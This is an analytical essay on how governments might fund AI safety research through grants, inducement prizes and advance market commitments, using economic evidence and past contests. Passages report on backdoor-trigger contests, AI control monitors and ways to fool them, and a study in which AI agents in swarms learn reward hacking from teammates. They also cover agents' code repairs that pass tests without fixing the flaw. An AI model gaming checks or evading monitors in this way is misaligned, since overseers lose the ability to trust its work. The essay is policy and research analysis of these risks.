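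Azoulay and colleagues traced the effects of such windfalls across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies in related areas, whether or not those patents cited the publicly funded work. If public research had simply replaced private research, the total would not have risen.

The estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A second method, which compares research areas without relying on windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.2 patents but is less certain to isolate the effect of the money. Azoulay and colleagues also note that companies could produce more patents while spending less, for instance by hiring NIH-trained scientists.

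More than half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to fund. Medicine as a whole benefits from this, since a result about cell division can help with both cancer and ageing. The same pattern would be a concern in AI, because much of the benefit of government-funded safety research could go to capabilities.

Moretti and colleagues studied company spending directly. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and aerospace always depends on them more than textiles do. The researchers used both facts to predict how much public research money each industry would receive for reasons unrelated to its commercial prospects. Across 26 industries over 23 years, a 10% increase in public funding led to 5–6% more company-funded research. Among French firms that received the money themselves, the same increase led to about 1.2% more.

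An extra dollar of public funding went with about $6 of extra company research at the OECD average, and an extra euro went with €0.85 in the French firms. The $6 figure does not transfer well to a safety budget, because it depends on how much companies already spend relative to the government. For American aerospace in 2002, where the government paid for a large part of the research, the same elasticity implies only about 64 cents per dollar. In an industry where companies outspend the government a hundred to one, it would imply about $52, which is hard to believe.

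The reasons for the effect give better guidance. Moretti and colleagues suggest three: public money can pay for laboratories and training that a company then uses for its own projects, knowledge spreads to other firms, and some firms cannot borrow enough for research they want to do. Large AI companies raise money easily, so the last reason applies mainly to start-ups. Shared facilities are more promising, because if a government built a secure environment for testing AI agents, a company might run tests there that it would not have paid to set up alone.

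Defence contractors may also do more research because they expect to sell weapons. Moretti and colleagues checked this by testing whether military spending other than research, such as equipment purchases, predicted company research. It did not, which suggests that expected sales were not the main cause, though they could not rule it out. A more serious problem for AI is that they counted all company research in the industry, so a safety grant that led an AI company to do more research on better products would count as a success.

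The amount of new research also depends on who picks the projects. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten argues that governments should reward programme managers for choosing socially useful projects and penalise them, or at least not reward them, for funding what companies would do anyway. He thinks this would be hard to implement. A manager's record looks best when projects succeed, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those a company would have paid for.

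Displacing a philanthropist's money does less harm than displacing a company's. If a government takes over a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded, the foundation can spend the money on other safety work, so much of it stays in the field.

### Safety research in name only

Researchers who want a grant have a reason to describe their work in terms the funder likes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) lists this as one of three ways capability research gets counted as safety research. The other two are that companies label capability work as safety to improve their public image, and that people tend to count anything from a well-known safety team as safety work.

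Ren and colleagues tested how well benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, separate safety from capability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the differences between the models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks, all scored so that a higher number meant a safer model.

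| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
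| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the two main American college entrance tests is 81.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could improve its "safety" score on them just by training a bigger model.

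Small differences in a test can matter a great deal. The Brier score, one measure of how well a model estimates its chance of being right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A related measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. It measures only how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, while the Brier score also reflects how often the model is right.

Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than budgets, and left out fields without established benchmarks, such as transparency, so their results do not show that half of safety funding goes to capability research. A high correlation also comes from comparing different models, most of which differ in size. A researcher can still develop a method that makes one particular model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on the same model would help, but point out that researchers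 tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. In work on recognising damaged images, for example, early measures adjusted for general capability, but later ones did not.

The numbers are also old. They come from models such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind those of 2026, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues noticed that some tests of resistance to trick questions may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 the scores mostly followed general capability. They recommend that researchers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and keep checking the old benchmarks. A government could make that reporting a condition of its grants at little cost.

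They also advise safety researchers to avoid problems that bigger models will probably solve, and to work on those that will remain or get worse. Public funders have a second reason to follow this advice. Companies will build more capable models anyway, so money spent on problems those models will solve is likely to be displaced as well.

Economists can partly check for relabelling in ordinary research by looking at productivity. If firms merely renamed other spending as research to collect subsidies, their industries would not become more productive. Moretti and colleagues found that productivity grew faster when defence research rose, so relabelling cannot explain all of the increase in reported research. The same check would not work for AI safety, because a rise in productivity could mean that the money had gone into capability research.

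### When real safety work speeds up capability

Some critics go further and argue that sincere alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, can speed up progress in AI capabilities. Ren and colleagues describe this argument and the replies to it. People prefer competent assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences also trains it to be more competent. They apply similar reasoning to scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Companies need this supervision to train such systems, so research on it may remove an obstacle to building more powerful models.

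Supporters of alignment research reply that a model able to do what people ask may not be willing to do it. A model might keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for the wrong goal, and a smarter model with the wrong goal is more dangerous. They therefore consider alignment research necessary even if it also makes models more useful. Defenders of scalable oversight ask how else anyone could tell whether a very capable model had hidden a flaw in the software it wrote. Critics answer that specialised tools, such as programs that search code for security flaws, could do part of the job.

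Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments on both sides and prefer measurement, but they measure benchmark scores, which cannot show whether a given grant led to a more powerful model sooner. This kind of spillover does happen, as it did with training on human feedback. It is unclear how much sooner capable chatbots arrived because of that training, since companies would have looked for other ways to make them helpful.

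The formula gives capability research a value of zero. If that research does harm, the funder should subtract the harm. In the example, £10 million produced £4.2 million of new safety research and £1.4 million of capability research. The programme would do net harm only if each pound of capability research did more than three times as much harm as a pound of safety research did good. That seems unlikely for most projects, because £1.4 million adds almost nothing to what companies already spend. The main danger is that a project makes a rare discovery that every company adopts.

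A reasonable response is to keep funding alignment research but choose topics carefully. Companies have good reason to pay for work that makes their products more useful, so displacement and capability spillovers tend to be high in the same projects. A government can reduce both by avoiding those projects.

### When AI agents do part of the research

The older estimates rely on data from when research needed people for almost every step. Goolsbee's data end in 1994 and Myers's in 2009. AI agents now write code, run experiments and analyse results. A funder can buy more of that work without waiting for new researchers to finish their doctorates, though it has to pay for the computing power.

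The pay leak will probably shrink. If agents do enough of the work for salaries to fall from 60% of the budget to 30%, and e stays at 1, the pay leak falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the net result rises from 0.42 to 0.51. Agents might also make it easier to change subject by helping researchers learn unfamiliar methods. They would help less with the other obstacle, which is that many scientists like their current subject.

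This is conjecture, and the opposite could happen. Someone still has to choose the question and judge whether the answer is right. If only a few hundred people can do that well for a given kind of safety research, cheap agents will make each of them more valuable, and employers will bid up their pay. More money would then buy many more experiments but little more understanding.

FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in *Nature* by James Evans and colleagues, who examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. This suggests that research output can grow quickly, although the scientists who take up AI may have been more productive to begin with, and papers vary in how much knowledge they contribute. The comparison also does not measure supply elasticity, which is how much research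 output responds when a government offers more money.

Agents could make the other two leaks worse. With agents, a company that has its own models can do a well-defined safety project quickly and cheaply, so it is more likely to do the project even without a grant. Agents also make it easy to rewrite a capability proposal in safety terms, or to produce many results on a benchmark that mostly measures capability. A grant for tools that automate safety experiments may also speed up capability experiments.

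### Measuring the leaks

A good programme could produce much more new safety research per pound than a bad one. With a pay leak of 0.20, no displacement and a relabelled share of 0.10, each pound produces £0.72 of new safety research. With a pay leak of 0.40, displacement of 0.50 and a relabelled share of 0.50, it produces £0.15. These figures are also invented, but none is far-fetched, and a government choosing between two programmes could easily be wrong about which is better.

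An agency could find out more at modest cost. Following the logic of the NIH study, it could choose by lottery among applications near its cutoff and track the losing applicants. If most of them do the project anyway with someone else's money, displacement is high. The agency could also ask grantees to report whether each new team member previously worked on safety, capability or another field, and what they earned before and after joining. To estimate the relabelled share, it could ask an independent team to apply each new method to a fixed model and measure the model's safety and general capability before and after.

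## Prizes

An inducement prize lets a government avoid picking a team in advance, but requires it to write an exact winning condition, which is very hard for much AI safety research.

### How a prize runs

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held contests for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, describe its procedure, which had the same steps as a modern prize:

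1. **Goal.** The society announced its prizes a year before each annual show. In 1856, for example, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade.
2. **Entry.** Inventors applied in writing. Non-members paid a small fee, and got it back if the judges found the machine genuinely new.
3. **Judging.** Engineers tested the machines on working farms. For ploughs, they built an instrument to measure how much force it took to pull each one.
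4. **Award.** The judges could refuse to pay. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that tied harvested corn into sheaves, because no entry worked well enough. An improved machine won it a year later.
5. **Publication.** The judges wrote a detailed report, and visitors to the show could inspect the machines.

Publication matters a great deal for safety research because the results are meant for other people to use. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software, required teams to agree to release their systems before they could accept a prize (DARPA, 2024).

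Entrants also have to trust the funder to pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed partial payment until 1773.

### How much work a purse buys

In the standard economic model of a contest, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. Suppose there are n equal teams and a purse of P. If one team spends x and each of the others spends y, its expected profit is:

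P × x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

The team keeps spending until an extra pound raises its expected winnings by only a pound. Since the teams are equal, they all end up spending the same amount:

spending per team = P(n − 1) / n²

total spending = P(n − 1) / n

If five teams compete for a £10 million prize, each spends £1.6 million, for a total of £8 million. A team that raised its spending to £2.6 million would improve its chance of winning from 20% to 29%. That improvement is worth about £0.9 million but costs an extra £1 million, so the team has no reason to spend more.

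| Teams | Each spends (£m) | Total (£m) | Expected profit per team (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 26 | 0.37 | 9.6 | 0.01 |

As more teams enter, their total spending approaches the purse, but each team spends less. This is a problem if the research has a minimum cost. If a serious attempt costs £3 million, five teams spending £1.6 million each may all fail, and the funder would need a purse of £18.75 million to get each team to spend £3 million.

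A funder can also limit the number of teams. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA used a semifinal to cut the field from 42 teams to seven (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). In the model, that cut raises each team's spending from 2.3% of the purse to 12.2%.

The £8 million also buys less than £8 million of distinct work, because rival teams have a reason to hide their early results and failures and so repeat each other's work. *AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026) suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share what they found.

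Some teams can't afford to enter. In the example, a team has to find £1.6 million in advance and has an 80% chance of losing it, a risk that a large company can take but a university group usually can't. Delaney therefore recommends combining push and pull funding in some cases. DARPA did this by arranging for each finalist to receive $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits.

### Whether paying later saves money

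Delaney also argues that prizes suit funders whose investments are growing quickly. A funder who won't pay out for several years can keep the money invested until then, which Delaney thinks could easily make it go more than twice as far.

A reader's comment under the article points out that this works only if the funder expects a higher return than the entrants do. Suppose the prize is £10 million, payable in three years, and everyone can earn 20% a year. The funder needs to set aside only £5.8 million today. But the prize is also worth only £5.8 million today to the entrants, so they put in only as much effort as they would for £5.8 million paid now.

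Delayed payment is usually a disadvantage for governments. A government that borrows at 4% would have to set aside £8.9 million for a prize that start-ups expecting a 20% return value at £5.8 million. The government still saves money if nobody wins.

### Why the Ansari XPRIZE drew ten times its purse

The XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit, offered the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent a combined total of more than $100 million. The model predicts total spending of $9.6 million.

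Under the model, teams would spend $100 million only if winning were worth about $104 million, so fame and later sales would have to be worth $94 million on top of the $10 million prize. Sales were a realistic hope, since Richard Branson licensed the winning technology for his space tourism company, Virgin Galactic. The $94 million is a rough figure, because some teams were probably too optimistic and losing teams could also sell what they had built.

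The farm machinery prizes also depended on later sales. On average, the prize money covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine. Manufacturers entered because a prize from the society was excellent advertising to farmers.

Some safety research could attract outside money in the same way. A team that won a prize for software that monitors AI agents could sell the software to companies that use agents. But a method for showing that a model conceals its goals has no obvious buyer, and the model's developer may prefer that nobody use it. For a prize like that, the government should assume that teams will spend no more than the purse, rather than ten times as much as in the Ansari XPRIZE, and should make the purse large enough to cover the full cost of the work.

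Delaney thinks publicity, an enjoyable problem and endorsements from well-known people can attract much more effort to a prize than the money alone would.

### What the farm machinery prizes achieved

Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents. When the society doubled the prize money for a type of machine, about 7% more inventors entered. Each extra medal raised the number of entrants by 12%.

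These figures could be misleading if the society offered more prizes in fields that were already popular. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule, so it could not favor popular fields. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the field, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century.

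They also checked whether inventors had simply moved from one type of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and only 95 of those changed fields. Prizes did not make a change of field significantly more likely. The 2011 working paper concludes that such changes "cannot" explain the boost to innovation, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), says that they explain part of it.

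Two other explanations remain possible. Inventors may have taken out patents mainly to stop rivals at the show from copying their machines, or they may have held back finished inventions until a year with a suitable prize. The evidence that prizes attracted more entrants is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led to more inventions.

*Prestige and Profit*, which examines several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. Inventors of commercially valuable work usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. A government that requires winners to publish everything may also struggle to attract companies with something to sell, though this matters less for safety research that nobody expects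 to sell.

### How often somebody wins

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 well-known prizes. Twelve had winners, one paid a partial award, two ended without a winner and three were still open in 2024. The median time to an award was three years.

The article takes a list of 18 prizes as evidence of a high success rate, but the list is a poor sample. Fifteen come from the XPRIZE Foundation, while the American government alone has supported more than 1,300 prizes. The article proposes new prizes, and one of its authors, Andy Konwinski, funds a prize himself. Awarding a prize also does not show that the prize caused the work.

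The two prizes without a winner failed in different ways. Google's prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon ran from 2007 to 2018, and no team managed it in time. The Archon prize for cheap and accurate genome sequencing ran from 2006 to 2013, when the XPRIZE Foundation cancelled it because companies were already making sequencing faster and cheaper. Much of the prize money would have rewarded work that was happening anyway.

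DARPA's Grand Challenge shows that a failed contest can still be useful. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in 2005. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a team from Stanford won. The Stanford team's leader and a leading member of its main rival later helped start Google's driverless car project. The contest tested what the agency wanted, a vehicle that could drive itself over rough ground, so a team could hardly win by a trick. Even so, driverless cars took many more years to reach paying customers.

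### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and is the closest large precedent for a government prize in AI security. DARPA offered $29.5 million in total. For the final, the organizers planted 63 security flaws in real open-source software, and seven AI systems searched for them without human help for about 143 hours.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

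Part of the improvement between the two rounds probably came from better language models, which the teams did not build. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single basic technique could find or repair about half of the planted flaws. A system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three, but several of the systems crashed or had configuration errors. The contest therefore rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new research, which is more useful to a government that wants a working tool than to one that wants a scientific breakthrough.

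After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that by March 2026 teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA paid out $830,000. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five operators. By then, general AI models could also find such flaws. The finalists say their own systems are much cheaper to run, but some of these teams sell security services.

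The contest also shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. An attacker can use a program that finds security flaws as easily as a defender can. DARPA reduced this problem by giving more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one, though each system still had to be good at finding them.

### Prizes for safety research

Prizes for AI safety research have been much smaller, and most came from charities or companies. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report honestly what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that, for every training method the centre had considered, it could describe a case in which the model would give a plainly bad answer despite knowing better. Entrants had to propose methods that avoided this failure.

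The centre received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 awards of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem, and the centre later published a paper about an open mathematical question it considers central to its approach. But the contest got many people to work on a difficult new problem within two months. It worked more like a set of small retrospective grants for good ideas than like a prize for a solution.

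The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal harmful behavior that training reinforces. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed a grand prize of $100,000 and $150,000 in other prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the resulting paper, reports that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes, all of them third prizes. The organizers explain in *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* that they found no robust problem of major long-term importance that deserved the grand prize.

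Some results did not last long. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, whatever its outcome. Larger models did worse on it until GPT-4 came out in 2023 and got nearly everything right. A commenter on the announcement noted that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 specifically to avoid the mistake, and suggested that future contests keep half of their tasks secret. The entry had met the winning condition, which did not require the problem to persist in better models.

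The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks in a contest called SafeBench and chose eight winners in 2025. A benchmark is fairly easy to judge because it is a finished product. Such contests should require entrants to report each benchmark's correlation with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel launched a $50,000 contest on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Entrants had to find the triggers in three large models and a small warm-up model. According to the official results, reported in entrant tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three found the trigger in the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

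The organizers knew the answers, so judging should have been simple. Entrants had a much harder time knowing whether they had succeeded, because large models have many oddities that nobody planted. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* having no principled way to distinguish these oddities from planted behavior. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, which conflicts with the official result. Even the warm-up model's trigger, which was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, was often set off by a general mention of pi.

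Some entrants also had help that a real investigator might not have. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant solved the first large model by comparing it with the original, unaltered version, which was public. If a developer had planted a backdoor during a model's original training, there would be no clean copy to compare it with. The entrant thinks the contest was partly meant to encourage new methods, and admits to having found none.

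### Writing a winning condition

Delaney warns that if a large prize has a badly written condition, people will meet the condition without doing what the funder wanted. The AI Cyber Challenge provides some evidence of how often this can happen. Zhang and colleagues gave two ordinary AI programming agents the challenge's 63 planted flaws to repair. A repair passed their automatic checks if the software built, the known attack failed, and the normal tests passed. One agent's repairs passed for 53 flaws and the other's for 57. Two people then examined the passing repairs by hand and rejected 20 of the 53 (38%) and 26 of the 57 (46%).

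Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the software did in ways the tests did not cover. The agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the checks let through a large share of bad work even though they were stricter than those in many contests.

Delaney suggests an AI control prize for whoever builds a monitor that reliably catches harmful actions by a stronger, untrustworthy model. If the only rule were that the monitor must catch 99% of harmful actions, a program that flags every action would win, so the rules also need a limit on false alarms. A limit of 1% would be too loose. If an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are harmful, the monitor could catch 99 of those and still raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, too many for anyone to use it. A limit of 0.01% would allow about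 100, which a person could check.

The monitor might also rely on quirks of the model used in the test and fail on others. The funder could test it on several models that entrants have never seen, and pay an independent team to try to get harmful actions past it. Each of these requirements makes the prize harder to win by a trick but more expensive to judge.

Existing contests use several other protections:

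- **Tests that do not exist yet.** Konwinski's K Prize offers $1 million for the first open-source AI system to score above 90% on a programming test. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, explains that the organizers collect the test problems only after entries close. In the first round, 616 teams entered without being able to see the problems.
- **Hidden cases and inspection.** AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, for a contest between AI agents that play video games, describes extra hidden tests and a review that disqualified entries with answers written into the code.
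- **A sealed answer.** The organizers of *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* published a coded record of the answer before the contest began. Nobody can read the answer from it, but everyone can later check that the organizers did not change it.
- **Trial rounds.** DARPA held three unscored rounds before its final. The semifinal had also exposed a bad rule, under which a team could earn points only for repairing flaws it had found itself. DARPA dropped it.
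- **Penalties for wrong entries.** DARPA's penalty was mild. If half of a team's submissions were wrong, it lost only 6% of its score on that task. Theori came third even though only 32% of its repairs were correct, an accuracy that would exhaust the patience of anyone maintaining real software.

A funder can also have a panel of experts choose the winner. This avoids a rigid rule, but it takes up a lot of the experts' time, and entrants may try to guess what the judges like. Even a prize with a perfect rule may draw researchers away from more important problems that have no prize.

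### When AI systems compete

Mathematical proofs have become very easy to judge. A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, so a judge need only confirm that the statement it proves is the one the funder meant. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with code in such a language. A government could offer prizes for theorems that matter to safety, such as a proof that a piece of security software never leaks a key.

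The companies with the strongest models are likely to win such prizes. They might prove the theorem without a prize, as they have done with many famous problems, and displacement would then be almost total. A strong favourite also discourages other teams. In the contest model, two equal teams competing for £10 million spend £5 million between them. If one team gets ten times as much research out of each pound, it has a 91% chance of winning, and total spending falls to about £1.7 million. This fits Delaney's view that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner.

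A government could restrict a prize to teams outside the leading companies, as Delaney suggests for awards for the best safety papers. Outsiders can rent the companies' public models but not their unreleased ones. Prizes for finding the right theorem to prove may be more useful, but they are much harder to judge, since someone has to decide whether a formal statement captures what people mean by a safe system.

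AI agents also make weak scoring rules more dangerous. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. A team using hundreds of agents in a contest could therefore submit work that games the rules without any person on the team intending it.

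The number of entries is growing as well. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest to train the best small language model, which attracted more than 2,000 submissions, many made with help from coding agents. OpenAI limited each training run to ten minutes on eight chips, so rerunning 2,000 entries would take about 2,700 chip-hours, a modest expense. Human review is harder to scale. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, producing the two agents' repairs cost $341, and checking them by hand took two person-weeks.

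Delaney hopes that AI systems will eventually do much of the judging. This would make it easier to handle many entries, but an AI judge may miss the same mistakes as an AI entrant, especially if both use the same model. For now, a funder should budget for human review of at least the leading entries.

### Safety problems that suit a prize

Delaney thinks the most promising subject for a prize is hardware that verifies how companies use AI chips. One proposal is to modify data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A funder could specify in detail the cost and performance of a working prototype, and pay a separate team to try to defeat it. It could also promise to buy the finished devices. Computer security also suits prizes because it is clear whether an attack has worked, although a failed attack does not prove that a system is secure.

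AI control comes next, since a contest can measure how often a monitor catches harmful actions. Delaney also sees some suitable problems in interpretability, such as finding a planted backdoor, but warns that the field changes direction quickly. A prize for reaching a goal by any method would stay relevant longer than one for improving a particular method, which could be out of date within a year.

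Delaney is pessimistic about a technical prize for alignment, because nobody can yet describe a solution precisely enough. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that someone has solved the problem. But progress will probably come in many small steps by different people, and one large prize at the end would reward them poorly. He thinks policy research is a bad fit for much the same reason, since a good policy idea is often harder to recognise than to come up with.

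Contests can also bring new people into a field, even where no one can define a solution. In its 2024 *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for AI agents that cooperate well, but its main aim was to build a community of researchers. Since safety researchers are scarce, attracting more of them may be a better reason to offer a small prize than the entries themselves. A government that runs a contest for this purpose should track how many entrants are new to safety research and how many are still working on it a year later.

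## Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for each unit of a product that a customer takes, whereas a prize pays for a product that passes a test, even if nobody uses it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 to get companies to develop vaccines for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people in poor countries. AI safety has a related difficulty, since the people a safety product protects are often not the people who would buy it.

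### What the contract contains

The contract first specifies what the product has to do and how a buyer will test it. An independent body should judge whether a product passes, because a funder that judges for itself could escape its promise by rejecting every product. The funder then promises to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price, or to top up the price on each unit until a fund runs out.

*Economic Perspectives on the Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) explains that in the vaccine version, donors pay a premium on the first doses, and in return the company agrees to keep supplying the vaccine at a lower price afterwards. Without this price cap, a sole supplier could use public money to develop the vaccine and then charge more than poor countries can pay.

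Users usually pay a small part of the price. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes this copayment as a sort of "kill switch". A vaccine might meet every written requirement and still be useless for a reason nobody foresaw. If countries won't pay even a small amount for it, the funder pays nothing either.

### Why the price has to be fixed before the work

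A developer spends most of its money before it has anything to sell. A powerful buyer can then force the price down to little more than the cost of making each unit, and the developer will accept because a small profit is better than none. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a developer will not start the work if it expects this to happen.

Kremer and colleagues model the price as the outcome of a bargain. In simplified form:

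price = c + b × (v − c)

Here c is the cost of making one unit, v is what a unit is worth to the buyer, and b is the developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Development costs don't appear in the formula because the developer has already spent that money and can't recover it by refusing to sell.

Suppose a device costs £1,000 to make and is worth £6,000 to a government. If the government is the only likely buyer, the seller's share of the £5,000 surplus, b, might be 0.1, which gives a price of £1,500 and a margin of £500. If the government had promised a price of £5,000 in advance, the margin would be £4,000, and each device would still be worth £1,000 more to the government than it paid.

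The promise has to bind the funder. Kremer and colleagues assume that the money sits in an account that the funder cannot use for anything else. They find that if the funder can spend it elsewhere, the basic form of AMC gives the developer no reason to invest. Allowing the developer to sue the funder would help make the promise believable.

Hold-up is probably a serious problem for safety products, because some of them would have only a few buyers, such as state AI institutes. Sellers could also exploit buyers. If a law required every data centre to install a certain device and only one firm made it, the firm could charge almost anything. An AMC with a price cap protects both buyers and sellers.

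### How large the promise has to be

A developer will invest only if its expected earnings cover the cost of development:

chance of success × margin per unit × quantity ≥ development cost

Suppose the device costs £20 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working. At a margin of £4,000 per unit, each promised unit is worth £1,000 to the developer on average, so the government has to promise to buy at least 20,000 units. If the developer expected the government to force the margin down to £500, it would need to sell 160,000 units.

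The government would pay £100 million if the device worked, which is £80 million more than the cost of production, and nothing if it failed. Since three in four attempts would fail, the government's average payment above production cost would be £20 million, the same as the development cost. But a successful developer would appear to have made £80 million from a £20 million investment, and newspapers would not report on the failures. A later government would be most tempted to break the promise after such a success.

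The figure of 20,000 is a minimum. If sales begin four years after the developer spends the money, and its investors want a return of 15% a year, the promise has to cover about 35,000 units. Competition also raises the number. If two developers each have a 25% chance of success and would split the order if both succeeded, the government has to promise about 22,900 units to make the work worthwhile for both, before allowing for the delay.

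### Inventing a product and building the factory

An AMC can target a product that needs years of research or one that is almost ready. When the product is almost ready, the problem is usually getting companies to build enough factories. Kremer and colleagues show that the contract should be different in each case.

A simple top-up can fail badly when the product is nearly ready. Suppose a £100 million fund adds £10 to the price of each of the first ten million doses. A company with no competitor could build a small factory and collect the money over ten years, or build one five times as large and collect it in two. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the payments have the same value today under both plans, so the top-up gives the company no extra reason to build the larger factory. A better contract gives each company a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it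 promises.

A product that is still far off needs a larger subsidy, because the subsidy must pay for research as well as factories. Writing a full specification years ahead is also much harder, which makes the copayment more useful. Most safety products that a government might want are still far off.

### The pneumococcal vaccine pilot

The largest test of the idea was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) tell the programme's history in *Advance Market Commitments*. They helped design it, so they know it well but have a stake in how people judge it.

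In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Pneumococcus was then killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and companies were running late-stage trials of vaccines against the strains common in poor countries.

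The programme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year and divided the fund according to how much of that each company promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That averages an extra 75 cents a dose over the 300 million doses in each contract, although the companies received the money on the early doses.

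Both companies promised more as Gavi asked for more, and their price later fell to $2.90. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a reported price of $2. For comparison, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137.

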